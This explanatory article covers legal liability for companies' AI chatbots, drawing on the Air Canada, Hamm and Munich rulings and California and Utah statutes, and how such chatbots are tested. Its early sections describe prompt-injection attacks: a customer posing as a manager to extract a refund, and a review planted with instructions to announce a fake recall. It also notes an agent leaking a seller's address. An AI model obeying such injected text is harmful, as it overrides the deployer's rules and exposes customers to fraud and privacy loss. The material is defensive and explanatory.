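# Legal responsibility for customer-facing AI chatbots, and how they are tested for prompt injection, accuracy and bias

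## How a customer-facing chatbot works and where it can fail

A customer-facing chatbot is a program on a company's website or app that immediately answers, in writing, questions customers ask in ordinary language. Older chatbots picked from replies that staff had written in advance. Newer ones compose each reply with a large language model, a system trained on enormous amounts of text to continue a piece of writing plausibly. Airlines, banks, shops and public bodies use chatbots to explain policies and track orders, and some now let them carry out transactions such as refunds.

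The model writes each reply when a customer sends a message, so no employee has approved the words before the customer reads them. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke, 2025) lists some of the better-known errors that have resulted. New York City's chatbot wrongly told business owners that they could take a cut of their employees' tips, and the chatbots of the tax services TurboTax and H&R Block gave wrong answers to simple questions about filing status. Courts have begun to decide who is responsible for such statements. In the best-known case, in 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed. Companies test their chatbots for accuracy, bias, resistance to manipulation and the handling of sensitive conversations. It helps both courts and testers to know which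 part of the chatbot went wrong and who controlled that part.

### The path of a message

An imaginary furniture shop accepts returns within 30 days of delivery. Its chatbot answers questions about the shop's policies, looks up orders, and can issue refunds of up to $200 without staff approval. A customer tells the chatbot that her lamp arrived three weeks ago and she wants to return it because she doesn't like it.

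The chat window only collects and displays text. The model usually runs on another company's computers. *When AI Meets the Web* (Kaya, Landerer and colleagues, 2025), a study of 17 chatbot plugins (ready-made add-ons for websites), describes two routes a message can take to the model. In the first, the shop's own web server sends the message straight to the company that runs the model, through an account the shop pays for. In the second, the message goes first to the firm that sells the chatbot, which forwards it and gives the shop a dashboard for settings and logs. In both cases, the model needs the earlier part of the conversation as well as the new message, so some part of the software has to store the conversation and send it to the model.

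An input filter may screen the message before the model receives it, for example to block abuse or remove a card number. The software then assembles everything the model will read, starting with the system prompt, the standing instructions that the shop or its vendor gives the model. These might require the model to be polite, discuss only the shop's goods and services, rely on the shop's documents and never reveal another customer's details.

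The next step is retrieval, in which a search component looks through the shop's documents for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the text the model receives. The model needs these passages because its training covered how shops in general describe their returns policies, but probably taught it nothing dependable about this shop's current one. Engineers call the whole arrangement retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a guide from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), compares it to an open-book exam. It can fail in two ways. The search component might return the warranty page when the customer asked about returns, or it might return the correct page and the model might still wrongly write "60 days".

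The language model takes the system prompt, the conversation and the retrieved passages together as input, and generates its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. No step in this process checks the finished reply against the returns policy.

If the customer wants to go ahead with the return, the chatbot needs tools. A tool is a function outside the model, such as an order lookup or a refund, that the model can call. To issue a refund, the model writes a request in a fixed format with an order number and an amount. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. The shop can state its $200 limit in the system prompt, which the model will usually follow, or it can build a check into the refund software, which will reject a larger amount whatever the model writes.

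An output filter may screen the reply before the customer sees it. IMDA notes that in systems with tools, this filter can also check that a requested action is safe and valid before the software executes it. Finally, the logs record what happened. If they hold only the conversation, the shop can see that a customer got a wrong answer but not whether the search or the model produced it. To find that out, the shop also needs a record of the retrieved passages, the tool calls and the version of the system prompt in use at the time.

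A customer-facing chatbot involves several parties. The model provider trains the model and usually runs it. The chatbot vendor builds the software around the model, unless the shop does that itself. The deployer is the company that offers the chatbot to its customers, whoever built it. Here that is the furniture shop, which chooses the documents and decides which tools to switch on. The other parties are the customer and any outsiders whose text the chatbot reads. For example, if the search component covers the shop's whole website, it includes product reviews, which anyone can write. The customer deals only with the shop, though an error may have started with the model provider, the vendor or an outsider.

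### Four failures at the furniture shop

A customer asks about returning a sofa that arrived 41 days ago. The chatbot replies that sofas in unopened packaging have a 60-day return period, but the shop's documents contain no such rule. She hires a van to return the sofa, and the warehouse staff turn her away. The chatbot's reply is a hallucination, a fluent statement by the model that is false or unsupported by its sources. Models produce such statements because they learn patterns of language, and shops' policies often contain exceptions like this one. In a grounded answer, the documents given to the chatbot support every claim. A grounded answer can still be wrong, for example if the shop forgot to replace last year's policy.

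Another customer, well past the 30 days, types that he is the regional manager, that the time limit does not apply today, and that the chatbot must refund $190 to his card. The chatbot issues the refund. His message is a prompt injection, which is text that makes a chatbot follow someone else's instructions instead of the deployer's. An injection is direct when the user types it, as here, and indirect when it is in content that the chatbot reads. For example, a prankster might post a review of a bookcase that includes a line instructing chatbots to announce a safety recall. When a customer asks about the bookcase, the search component retrieves the review, and the reply warns her of a recall that never happened. Both attacks work because instructions and data reach the model through one channel, and models, as Kaya and colleagues explain, cannot reliably separate them. Providers train their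 models to give the system prompt more authority than users' messages or retrieved text, which reduces the problem but does not remove it.

People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, which means getting round the model provider's own safeguards. Kaya and colleagues describe jailbreaking as a conflict between a user and the provider, while prompt injection also involves the application's developer, whose intentions the attacker subverts. For example, a customer who gets a shop's chatbot to explain how to make a weapon has broken the provider's rules, while one who gets it to issue an undeserved refund has broken only the shop's. However, IMDA notes that people commonly call direct prompt injections "jailbreaks", and it uses the word itself for overriding an application's own safety controls. A buyer who sees a low "jailbreak" rate in a vendor's brochure should therefore check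 what the testers were trying to achieve, because they may have tried only to elicit violent content and never tested the refund tool.

The third failure, bias, is harder to spot because customers see only their own conversations. A system is biased if it systematically treats some groups worse without a legitimate reason. Suppose two customers ask the shop's chatbot the same question about a scratched table, one in standard American English and the other in African American English. The first gets the 30-day rule and a link to the returns form, while the second gets a vague reply and a request to rephrase. Bias can affect decisions, such as who gets a goodwill refund, or how well the chatbot works for different people, which researchers call a quality-of-service harm. Harvey and colleagues found quality-of-service harm when they audited Rufus, Amazon's shopping chatbot. It gave lower-quality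 responses to prompts in minoritized English dialects, and the gap was wider when the prompts contained typos.

Finally, a woman writes that the bed she ordered was for her husband, that he died last week, and that she no longer sees the point of anything. The chatbot gives her the 30-day rule and the link to the form. The reply is accurate, nobody has attacked the system, and any other customer would have got the same answer. The shop has still failed her, because its chatbot should have stopped discussing returns and transferred the live conversation to a member of staff, which is called a handover.

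### Why testing the model is not enough

Model providers test their models extensively, and deployers benefit from those tests to some extent. But the tests cover only the language model, which is just one part of the chatbot that the furniture shop's customers use.

TruthfulQA, a widely used test of whether models repeat falsehoods, has 817 questions in 38 subject areas. Mökander and colleagues (2023) point out in *Auditing large language models* that even a strong score on it does not imply truthfulness in a specialised domain. A shop's returns policy is one such domain, and no model will describe it correctly if the search component supplies the wrong page.

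In 2025 Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of IMDA, paired 17 organisations that had deployed generative AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms. The applications included a customer service chatbot for Malaysian utilities and public bodies, and Changi Airport's virtual concierge. Its *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) describes existing work on model safety as "necessary, but not sufficient", because the acceptable level of error depends on context, with a hospital able to tolerate far less than an internal helpdesk, and because every data source and connected system adds a place where something can break. The testers seldom used off-the-shelf benchmarks, except to check for harmful content in public-facing applications. The organisers did not ask for the test results, so the pilot is better evidence of how practitioners test than of how well the 17 applications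 performed.

IMDA gives some findings from one of the 17, an internal chatbot at a high-tech manufacturer. Safeguards that worked in English could fail in Chinese. Retrieval made the chatbot's answers more relevant but also gave it more confidential material to leak. An English-language test of the model without retrieval would have missed both problems.

Bias is harder to test for because what counts as unjust discrimination depends on the setting and the jurisdiction. Mökander and colleagues therefore doubt that testing the model alone can establish much about it. Earlier researchers showed models tweets in different dialects and asked them to guess the writer's occupation or choose a criminal sentence, with disturbing results. Customers don't ask a furniture shop's chatbot to do these tasks, and Harvey and colleagues argue that such methods cannot be applied directly to chatbots.

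Mökander and colleagues sort audits by what the auditor examines:

- A governance audit examines the organisation that develops the model, including its procedures, its incentives and who is responsible for what.
- A model audit examines the model's capabilities and limits before anyone adapts it to a particular use.
- An application audit examines the finished product: whether its purpose is lawful and suits the model, and how its outputs affect people.

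Governance, model and application audits require very different access. Governance auditors need the provider's documents and staff, and model auditors need to examine the model's internals. Application auditors can often just put questions to the product and study the answers. A furniture shop cannot inspect its model provider, but it can question its own chatbot as often as it likes. So can a regulator or a claimant's expert. Harvey and colleagues audited Rufus using only this method.

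Mökander and colleagues would make governance and model audits obligatory for providers and use application audits more selectively. That may be a sensible way to allocate limited auditors across an industry. In a dispute between a shop and its customer, however, application audits seem more important, because the application produced the disputed words. Mökander and colleagues also insist that application audits continue after launch. The shop needs this because it will edit its policies, its vendor will adjust the system prompt, and its provider will replace the model, and after each change the old test results will describe an earlier version of the chatbot.

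### Singapore's Starter Kit

IMDA's voluntary Starter Kit, which reached version 1.0 in January 2026, is among the more detailed public guides to testing applications. IMDA drew on the 2025 pilot and a consultation with more than 60 companies, and organised the guide around five risks.

| Risk | What testers look for in the output | Parts to inspect | At the furniture shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination and inaccuracy | Correct, grounded answers on the chatbot's own subject, and a suitable refusal on others | Retrieval | A 60-day return period that no document contains |
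| Bias in decision making | Different results across groups, or after a change to one personal attribute | Model, system prompt, input filters | Fewer goodwill refunds for customers with certain names |
| Undesirable content | Harmful, illegal or policy-breaking replies, and needless refusals | Filters, system prompt | An insulting reply to an angry customer |
| Data leakage | Sensitive information, and how easily a user can extract it | Filters, system prompt | Another customer's home address |
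| Vulnerability to adversarial prompts | Resistance to direct and indirect prompt injection | Filters, system prompt | A refund for a man posing as the regional manager |

The shop's four failures do not all fit neatly into this list. Giving worse answers to speakers of one dialect is not obviously a "decision", although IMDA's method of comparing error rates across groups would work there too. The list has no entry that covers the bereaved customer. IMDA does treat topics such as suicide and abuse as more severe and calls for a clear approach to handling them, but a shop that tested only for the five risks could overlook her.

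The work has three steps: identify the relevant risks, test for them, and assess the results. IMDA wants companies to set their pass marks during the first step, so that nobody changes them after seeing the scores. It sets no universal pass mark, reasoning that a medical application needs more accuracy than a general enquiry service. For grave matters such as self-harm, however, it expects no failures on the known test cases. For most other risks, a pass means that the chatbot met a standard its deployer chose, and an outsider would want to know how strict that standard was.

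Within the testing step, IMDA separates output testing from component testing. Output testing checks whether the application's replies are acceptable, without examining how it produced them. Component testing examines the parts inside, either by testing one on its own or by removing one and seeing what changes. IMDA recommends component testing after good results as well as bad ones, because a correct reply can hide a fault. Suppose the shop's chatbot correctly tells a customer that the return period is 30 days, although the search component returned a page about mattress care. The model guessed 30 days, which is a common return period, and the reply would pass an output test. If the shop then shortens the period to 14 days, the chatbot will go on answering "30".

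A chatbot that can move money needs a further check. In October 2026 IMDA released a separate kit for testing AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety* (Chee, 2026) describes it as an extension of the January kit. Testers using it check which tools the agent used, what information it opened and whether it kept within its permissions. *No single safeguard is sufficient* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports one of the incidents that IMDA's chief executive cited at the launch, in which an agent handling an online sale gave the buyer the seller's home address and arranged a visit without the seller's knowledge. The furniture shop's refund tool carries a similar risk on a smaller scale. The chatbot could open a stranger's order before finding the right one and still send the customer a correct confirmation,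 in which case only the log of its tool calls would show the error.

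## Whether a chatbot's words count as the company's own

A company can communicate only through means such as its staff, price labels and website. Courts have long treated what customers learn from these as the company's own statements, and they now have to decide whether to treat chatbot output the same way. Attribution means legally treating a chatbot's output as the statement or act of a particular person or company. It does not by itself make the company liable, since the statement may be lawful. But without attribution, a customer suing over a false answer needs another ground, such as the company's failure to supervise the chatbot.

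### The argument for attribution

The argument has three premises:

- The company chose to run the chatbot.
- The company could steer what the chatbot told customers.
- The company used the chatbot to sell its goods or services.

From these it follows that the chatbot's answers are the company's own statements.

A furniture shop's decision to put a chatbot on its website would not be enough by itself to make the chatbot's words the shop's own. The shop also chooses to publish product reviews there, and a review remains the opinion of the customer who wrote it. But the shop steers its chatbot through the system prompt and the documents it chooses. Because the chatbot is there to help sell furniture, its answers fall under advertising and consumer protection law. That purpose also makes it seem fair to attribute the answers to the shop, since the company that profits from them then bears the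 risk that they are wrong. The claim about steering is the easiest to dispute, because nobody at the shop can predict the exact sentence the model will write.

### The Hamm judgment

A German court considered all three premises in May 2026. The defendant, Aesthetify, offers beauty treatments such as Botox injections. Its two managing directors, known as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick, are doctors who star in their own reality show (DLA Piper, 2026). Neither is a *Facharzt*, or specialist, a title that German doctors earn by completing recognised further training and passing an examination.

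On 3 April 2025 someone asked the chatbot on Aesthetify's website three questions about Rick and Nick. The chatbot said yes when asked whether they were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. When asked which specialist title they held, it named "aesthetic medicine". When asked only whether they were specialists, it said they were specialists in "aesthetic treatments". Neither man holds the surgical title, and the other two titles do not exist. Each answer ended with an offer to book an appointment. The website had never described the two men as specialists, although it had advertised the specialist titles of other doctors at the practice.

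A week later a consumer association, the Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen, sent Aesthetify a warning letter. The company switched the chatbot off and had it changed. A new prompt instruction required neutral answers to questions containing the word *Facharzt*, and a new filter removed the word from the chatbot's output. Aesthetify admitted that the answers had been wrong and called them a regrettable technical mistake. But it refused to sign a penalty-backed undertaking not to repeat them, and the association sued for an injunction.

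German unfair competition law prohibits misleading commercial acts. It defines a commercial act as a person's conduct, for the benefit of a business, that is directly connected with selling. The offers of an appointment clearly connected the answers with selling, so the dispute was about whether the answers were Aesthetify's "conduct".

Aesthetify said its chatbot's words were not the company's own. It argued that the chatbot worked autonomously by calculating probabilities and that nobody at the company controlled individual answers, so none of them resulted from a human decision. An outside firm had built and configured the chatbot using only Aesthetify's web pages and FAQs, which did not contain the error.

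The Higher Regional Court of Hamm rejected these arguments on 12 May 2026 (case 4 UKl 3/25). It interpreted "conduct" broadly, to include what a company does by technical means. It relied on a 2021 decision of the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, about software that generated contracts from details users entered. No employee decided what any particular contract would contain, but the Federal Court of Justice still treated producing it as an act of the company behind the software.

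The Hamm judges recognised that the generator combined passages people had written in advance and that the chatbot perhaps did not. They thought this made no legal difference, because in both cases software handled the individual request without human involvement, and the chatbot also drew on material Aesthetify had supplied. They concluded that an AI system's statements are commercial acts of its operator, because the operator sets the system running and has sufficient influence over it.

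The court inferred that Aesthetify had decisive influence over how the chatbot communicated, mainly because the company had easily stopped the false answers once the association complained. The court reasoned that even if Aesthetify did not control each answer, it could set the limits within which the chatbot worked.

The repair seems to prove somewhat less than this, because it shows only that Aesthetify could suppress a word after learning that it caused trouble, and all three false answers happened to contain that word. If the furniture shop's chatbot invents a 60-day return period, the shop cannot filter out the number 60 without also blocking table widths and delivery times that contain it. Aesthetify's filter presumably also blocks specialist titles that other doctors at the practice really hold. A company therefore has much better control over which subjects its chatbot discusses than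 over what it writes about them. That control may still be enough to attribute the chatbot's words to the company, because a company that cannot make its chatbot reliable on some subject can have it refer those questions to staff.

Aesthetify also tried to rely on the rules for businesses that give other people an opportunity to break the law. The operator of an online marketplace, for example, has to act against unlawful offers by its sellers, but only as far as is possible and can fairly be expected. Aesthetify argued that it had no such duty because it could not have foreseen the chatbot's false answers. The court held that these rules did not apply, because the chatbot was not a third party and the infringement was Aesthetify's own. It added that Aesthetify would have lost even under those rules, since it should have taken precautions before launch.

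The court ordered Aesthetify to stop making the three claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each culpable breach, and to pay the association €260 for the cost of its warning letter. It also allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, which could still reject the comparison with its own 2021 decision. The law firm CMS's case summary, *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), lists the judgment as not final as of June 2026. DLA Piper nevertheless considers the case one of the emerging signs that judges will apply the same standards to chatbot statements as to static content.

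### Google's AI Overviews

Sixteen days after the Hamm judgment, a regional court in Munich reached a similar conclusion about a very different system, Google's AI Overviews, which are summaries that Google's model writes and displays above the ordinary search results. In January 2026, two summaries appeared for searches that combined the name of a Munich publisher's online shop with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. Both began with "Yes" and linked the publisher to dubious practices and fraud. The model had confused the publisher with unrelated companies. The first source it cited, a law firm's article, did not mention the publisher.

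German courts have long protected search engines from liability for the pages they list. The operator has to act only when someone notifies it of an obvious violation. The Federal Court of Justice reasoned in 2018 that people could not make sensible use of the internet without search engines, and that an operator cannot investigate pages whose authors it has no contact with. Google asked for the same protection for its summaries.

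In LG München I (2026), a German regional court (*Landgericht*, or LG) held that the AI summaries were Google's own content. While a list of search results only helps users find what other people have written, the summaries answered the question in new words, under headings that none of the sources used, and advised readers what to do. Most importantly, they contained claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. The court held Google responsible for what the AI produced because Google had introduced it and only Google could influence its algorithms.

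The court also thought the reasons for protecting search engines did not apply to the summaries. People don't need the summaries to use the internet, and Google can check a summary against its source pages without contacting anyone. The court distinguished a 2013 decision that had similarly limited Google's duties for autocomplete, because autocomplete suggests a question while an Overview gives an answer. The publisher also could not sue the linked websites, since they had never made the accusations. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, nobody would be answerable for a summary that took some effort to prove false.

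In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno (2026) calls the falsehood in the Munich case ordinary but the theory of liability far from ordinary. According to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*, a Frankfurt court had already accepted in September 2025 that a false AI Overview could be unlawful, but it dismissed that claim because the Overview was not false. The Munich ruling is only an interim injunction, and as of mid-June 2026 Google was planning to appeal (So, 2026, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*).

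On 1 June 2026, four days after the Munich ruling, a Berlin court took a different view of the same product. A perfume distributor had complained that Google's AI answers named its brands alongside cheaper imitations. In LG Berlin II (2026), the court dismissed the distributor's application. It held that a reasonably attentive user sees an AI summary as a new format for search results and does not expect Google to create content of its own. It also found that Google did not steer the content, which depended on what third parties published.

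The law firm SKW Schwarz, in *KI Flash* (2026), argues that the two decisions do not necessarily contradict each other. The Berlin case concerned trademark law, under which Google would be liable only if it had used the brands in its own commercial communication. The Berlin summaries also stayed largely within their sources, whereas the Munich summaries included an invented connection between companies. These differences explain the courts' results better than their reasoning. The Munich court attributed the output to Google because Google influences the algorithms, and the Berlin court declined to do so partly because Google does not determine what they produce. Both descriptions are accurate, but the courts seem to disagree about which one matters.

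### Why a shop's chatbot is the easier case

Google argued in both cases that it passes on what other people have written. A furniture shop cannot argue this about its own returns policy, because it wrote the policy, chose the documents that its chatbot searches, and is the one party that customers would expect to know the answer. The shop is also trying to sell them something. A customer who asks its chatbot about returns is asking the shop itself, unlike someone who asks Google about a publisher and knows that Google is not the publisher.

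The Berlin court drew a similar distinction between Google and a website operator in an earlier case. The Federal Court of Justice had held that operator responsible for brand names connected with its site's internal search function. The operator had used the names in its own commercial communication and had itself brought about the selection of results by automatically analysing customers' behaviour. A shop's chatbot is much more like that internal search function than like Google's search engine.

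One part of the Munich court's reasoning, though, applies less well to a shop that rents its model from another company. The court stressed that Google alone could influence the algorithms, but such a shop cannot influence its model's algorithms. The Hamm judgment is therefore the more useful precedent for a typical deployer, because that court found that an instruction and a filter gave sufficient control, and almost any deployer can add those.

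Cases are harder when a shop's chatbot does pass on other people's words, for example by summarising product reviews or describing goods that independent sellers offer through the shop's website. The shop could argue, as Google did in Berlin, that customers recognise the answer as a summary of what others have written. Under the Munich court's reasoning, this defence would be much weaker if the chatbot reported a safety defect that no reviewer had mentioned.

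### Statutes that remove the excuse

California and Utah have passed laws that prevent a company from blaming its AI. California's Assembly Bill 316 (AB 316) took effect on 1 January 2026 and is now section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code. It bars any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The wording covers the whole supply chain, since the model provider and the vendor developed the chatbot and the shop used it.

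The California Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant who had succeeded with this defence when it analysed the bill in *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025). Its example of a failed attempt was Air Canada, which had called its chatbot a "separate legal entity". Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, objected that courts might read the bill as excluding all evidence about how an AI system behaved, even evidence relevant to causation, whether the harm was foreseeable, or the fault of others. The committee replied that defendants could still present such evidence. The Senate clarified this in amendments in September 2025, according to a later analysis by the California Legislature, *AB 316*, and the final text expressly preserves evidence on all three matters.

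AB 316 therefore removes one defense, but the plaintiff still has to prove every element of her claim. Suppose a customer in California sues the furniture shop for negligence after hiring a van to return a sofa that the shop would not accept. The shop cannot argue that the chatbot acted on its own, but it can argue that no reasonable company would have foreseen the chatbot's answer. Courts may find these arguments hard to separate, because a defendant can support both with the same evidence that language models are unpredictable.

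Utah's rule is narrower because it applies only to statutes that the state's Division of Consumer Protection enforces, so it would not cover an ordinary negligence claim. Under section 13-77-102 of the Utah Code, in the chapter *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), it is no defence to a violation of those statutes that generative AI made the unlawful statement, carried out the unlawful act or played a part in the violation. An earlier section on the subject, *Generative artificial intelligence* (2024), came into force in May 2024, and the Utah Legislature's *S.B. 226* (2025) replaced it a year later.

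Utah's chapter defines generative AI as a system that is trained on data, is designed to simulate human conversation, and produces unscripted output "with limited or no human oversight". Because the rule is written for such systems, a company can hardly excuse a chatbot's answer by saying that no employee oversaw it.

Within their scope, the two statutes have much the same practical effect as a rule that a chatbot's words are the company's own, though neither contains such a rule. This is because a customer cannot sue a chatbot, and the company can no longer blame the chatbot in its defense.

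### Objections to attribution

Aesthetify's best argument was probably that nobody had intended the chatbot to say this particular sentence. The comparison with the contract-document generator does not fully answer that argument. Whoever wrote the generator's passages had decided what each would contain, but no one at Aesthetify had decided to call the two men specialists, and the company's own documents did not support the claim. The Hamm court relied on an earlier human decision. Aesthetify had chosen to put this chatbot, set up in this way, on its website, and the court considered that sufficient.

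There is also a practical reason to accept the court's answer. If attribution required a decision behind every sentence, a company could avoid responsibility for wrong information by replacing its service staff with a chatbot. Its customers would have nobody to hold responsible for a false statement, as would have happened to the Munich publisher if Google had won.

In the Munich case, the absence of a human author counted against Google. The company could in principle rely on freedom of expression for the opinions in its summaries, but the court gave this interest less weight because an algorithm had generated those opinions and they did not express anyone's conviction. The court saw the summaries mainly as part of Google's business. A company that argues that nobody meant what its chatbot wrote may therefore weaken a defence based on freedom of expression.

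Aesthetify objected that no one could establish whether the false answers came from the wording of the questions, faulty training data, missing safeguards or a combination. The court accepted that outsiders cannot trace how the chatbot arrives at an answer, but did not think this prevented attributing the answers to the company. That seems right for training data and safeguards, because both are part of how the company's system was made and the customer has no influence over them. The customer does choose the wording of the question, but these questions were neutral, so the court did not have to decide what happens when a leading question provokes a false answer.

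Opacity can also make an injunction more likely. Google told the Munich court that its system had since changed and no longer displayed the disputed summaries. The court granted the injunction anyway, partly because nobody could rule out that the algorithms would produce the same claims again. Where liability requires carelessness, opacity may instead help the company, because it can argue that it could not have foreseen the error. AB 316 leaves room for this argument. The argument is much less useful against an injunction like the one in Munich, which does not depend on fault.

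### Deployer and vendor

Many deployers will also say that someone else built the chatbot. Aesthetify named the firm that developed and configured its chatbot, but the court rejected this defence too. German unfair competition law makes a business responsible for infringements by those it engages, and the court applied this rule to the outside firm. The result makes sense for a customer who dealt only with the deployer and had no reason to know a vendor existed.

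The vendor may still end up paying. A deployer and its vendor can agree on an indemnity, which is a promise by one party to cover certain losses of the other, and a cap, which limits how much one party can recover. These terms decide which company bears the loss from a customer's claim, but they cannot reduce what the customer may claim, because she never agreed to them.

Suppose a fault in the vendor's search component leads the furniture shop's chatbot to give hundreds of customers the wrong return period, which costs the shop $60,000 in compensation. The vendor has promised to indemnify the shop for faults in its software, but the contract caps this at one year's fees, or $12,000. The shop recovers $12,000 and bears the other $48,000. Without a cap, it could recover the full amount if the vendor could pay. The customers receive the same compensation in either case. The vendor may have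 a similar contract with the model provider, with its own cap.

To use the indemnity, the shop has to show that the vendor was at fault, so the technical questions that mattered little in Hamm become important. If the search component returned the wrong page, the vendor is probably responsible, but if the shop forgot to replace last year's policy, the shop is. Aesthetify's evidence that its own web pages and FAQs were correct did not defeat the consumer association's claim, but it might help in a dispute with the firm that built the chatbot. A deployer whose vendor keeps the logs therefore needs a contractual right to see them.

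The law may also divide responsibility, regardless of the contract. AB 316 allows a defendant to present evidence of another party's fault, so if a customer sues a shop in California, the shop can try to show that its vendor was partly to blame. The state's ordinary rules on shared fault determine how much this changes the shop's share of the damages. The customer may also be able to sue the vendor directly, and AB 316 would prevent the vendor, too, from blaming the AI.

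A company can pass a debt on to its vendor more easily than an injunction. The Hamm court's order binds Aesthetify even if another firm maintains the chatbot. If a vendor's update brought back the false titles, the association could apply for a fine against Aesthetify, and the court would consider whether Aesthetify was at fault for the breach. Aesthetify can contractually require its vendor to test each update and repair errors quickly, but it remains responsible to the court for obeying the order.

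## When a wrong answer is unlawful, and what a disclaimer changes

A false answer can count as the company's own statement without breaking any law. If the furniture shop's chatbot describes an ash table as oak and the customer buys a chair instead, she has lost nothing and has little to sue over. A customer who loses money by relying on a wrong answer can sue for negligent misrepresentation in common-law countries such as Canada. Consumer associations and public authorities can act against misleading statements before anyone has lost money. If the answer damages someone else's reputation, that person can sue for defamation. Against all of these claims, companies argue that users know AI makes mistakes and that a notice on the screen reminded them.

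### Negligent misrepresentation and the Air Canada case

On 11 November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario. Moffatt visited Air Canada's website the same day to find a flight from Vancouver to Toronto, and asked the chatbot about the airline's reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to a page where Air Canada stated that it did not accept applications after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets in both directions and applied for the reduced rate six days after the conversation. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline would not refund the difference.

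Moffatt took the dispute to a small-claims body in British Columbia without a lawyer. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal set out five things that a customer must prove, and found all of them:

- The company owed the customer a duty of care. Air Canada did, because it was selling a service to a consumer.
- The statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading. The airline's own web page contradicted the chatbot.
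- The company made the statement negligently. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate.
- The customer reasonably relied on the statement. Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full price.
- The reliance caused a loss, which was the difference between the two fares.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The much-quoted phrase "separate legal entity" comes from the tribunal's summary of this argument. The tribunal called the argument "a remarkable submission" and said the chatbot was just part of the website, for which the airline was responsible.

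The tribunal had very little evidence for its finding on care. Air Canada gave it no information about what kind of chatbot the airline used, and apparently none about how anyone had checked the chatbot's answers, so the tribunal never had to decide how much checking would have been enough. A company that could show a serious testing programme would at least have an argument that Air Canada did not make.

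Air Canada's best point on reliance was that the chatbot's answer linked to the page with the correct rule. The tribunal replied that the airline had not explained why customers should double-check one part of its website against another, or why the linked page was "inherently more trustworthy". Customers use a chatbot largely to avoid reading the policy pages themselves, so the tribunal's reasoning seems right for an answer specific enough to name a deadline and a form to fill in.

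The tribunal calculated that Moffatt had paid C$1,630.36 for flights that should have cost C$979.48, and awarded the difference of C$650.88. (The fares and taxes it lists give a difference of C$670.88. The tribunal made two addition errors of C$10 each, and both reduced the award.) Interest of C$36.14 and C$125 in tribunal fees brought the total to C$812.02. The bereavement fare used in the calculation was an estimate that an employee had given Moffatt by phone. Air Canada offered no other figure, and the tribunal inferred that the airline had no better evidence.

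In this case the damages equalled the discount that the chatbot had described, but damages for misrepresentation don't always give customers what they were told they would get. They are meant to put the customer where she would have been without the false statement. The furniture shop's customer hired a van on the 42nd day because the chatbot had invented a 60-day return period. Without that answer, she would have kept her sofa and not paid for the van, so she can claim the cost of the van. To get the price of the sofa back, she would have to argue that the chatbot's answer was a promise that bound the shop.

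Lawyers around the world cite the case, though it has little force as precedent. The tribunal resolves claims of up to C$5,000 (AHBL, *Recent Aviation Decisions from the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal*), and its decisions do not bind the courts. It decided this case on written submissions. Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) describes the decision as an incremental step from earlier cases about pre-programmed tools.

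The step may have been even smaller, because nothing in the decision shows that the chatbot used a language model. The conversation took place 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so an employee may well have written the reply in advance. Carelessness is easier to prove when a person wrote the wrong rule than when a model generated it. A company whose model hallucinates can argue that it took sensible precautions and that some errors would have got through anyway. Moffatt's case does not settle whether that argument would succeed.

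### Misleading consumers

Consumer protection law often applies whether or not a company took care. Under German unfair competition law, which implements a 2005 EU directive, a court can order a company to stop making a false or misleading statement if it is likely to lead consumers to a decision they would not otherwise have made. In the Hamm case over the beauty doctors' invented titles, the consumer association could therefore get an injunction without proving that the company had been careless or producing a patient who had booked treatment because of the titles.

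A single wrong answer to one customer can be unlawful. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which UPC, a Hungarian cable company, had given a customer the wrong end date for a billing period. He relied on that date when he cancelled, and ended up paying two providers at once. UPC's mistake was unintentional, it affected only him, and he could have worked out the right date himself. The court held that none of this prevented the answer from being a misleading commercial practice. The facts are close to Moffatt's, and under this ruling a link to the correct page would be a poor defence.

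Compensation is harder to get than an injunction. Since May 2022, German consumers have been able to claim damages for misleading practices, but they must prove a loss and at least negligence. American law has a similar division. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, can act against a claim that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers on a point that matters to them. It need not prove that the company meant to deceive or that anyone lost money. Consumers who sue usually rely on state statutes, many of which require proof of a loss.

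A disclaimer matters under these laws only if it changes the impression consumers get. The FTC's guide to online advertising, *.com Disclosures* (2013), explains that a disclosure can qualify or limit a claim but cannot cure a false one. A shop can therefore advertise free delivery and add, clearly and close by, that the offer excludes islands. But if its chatbot invents a 60-day return period, "AI can make mistakes" does not qualify that claim, because the customer still doesn't know that the figure is wrong or what the right one is.

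### Defamation: Walters v. OpenAI

Defamation law protects the person a false statement is about, who is often not the person who asked the question. Suppose a customer asks the furniture shop's chatbot about a local upholsterer, and it falsely replies that he was convicted of fraud. The upholsterer never used the chatbot, agreed to its terms or saw its warnings.

In the United States, a person suing for defamation must prove that the statement was false and that the defendant was at fault. A private person generally has to show negligence. A public figure has to show "actual malice", which means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

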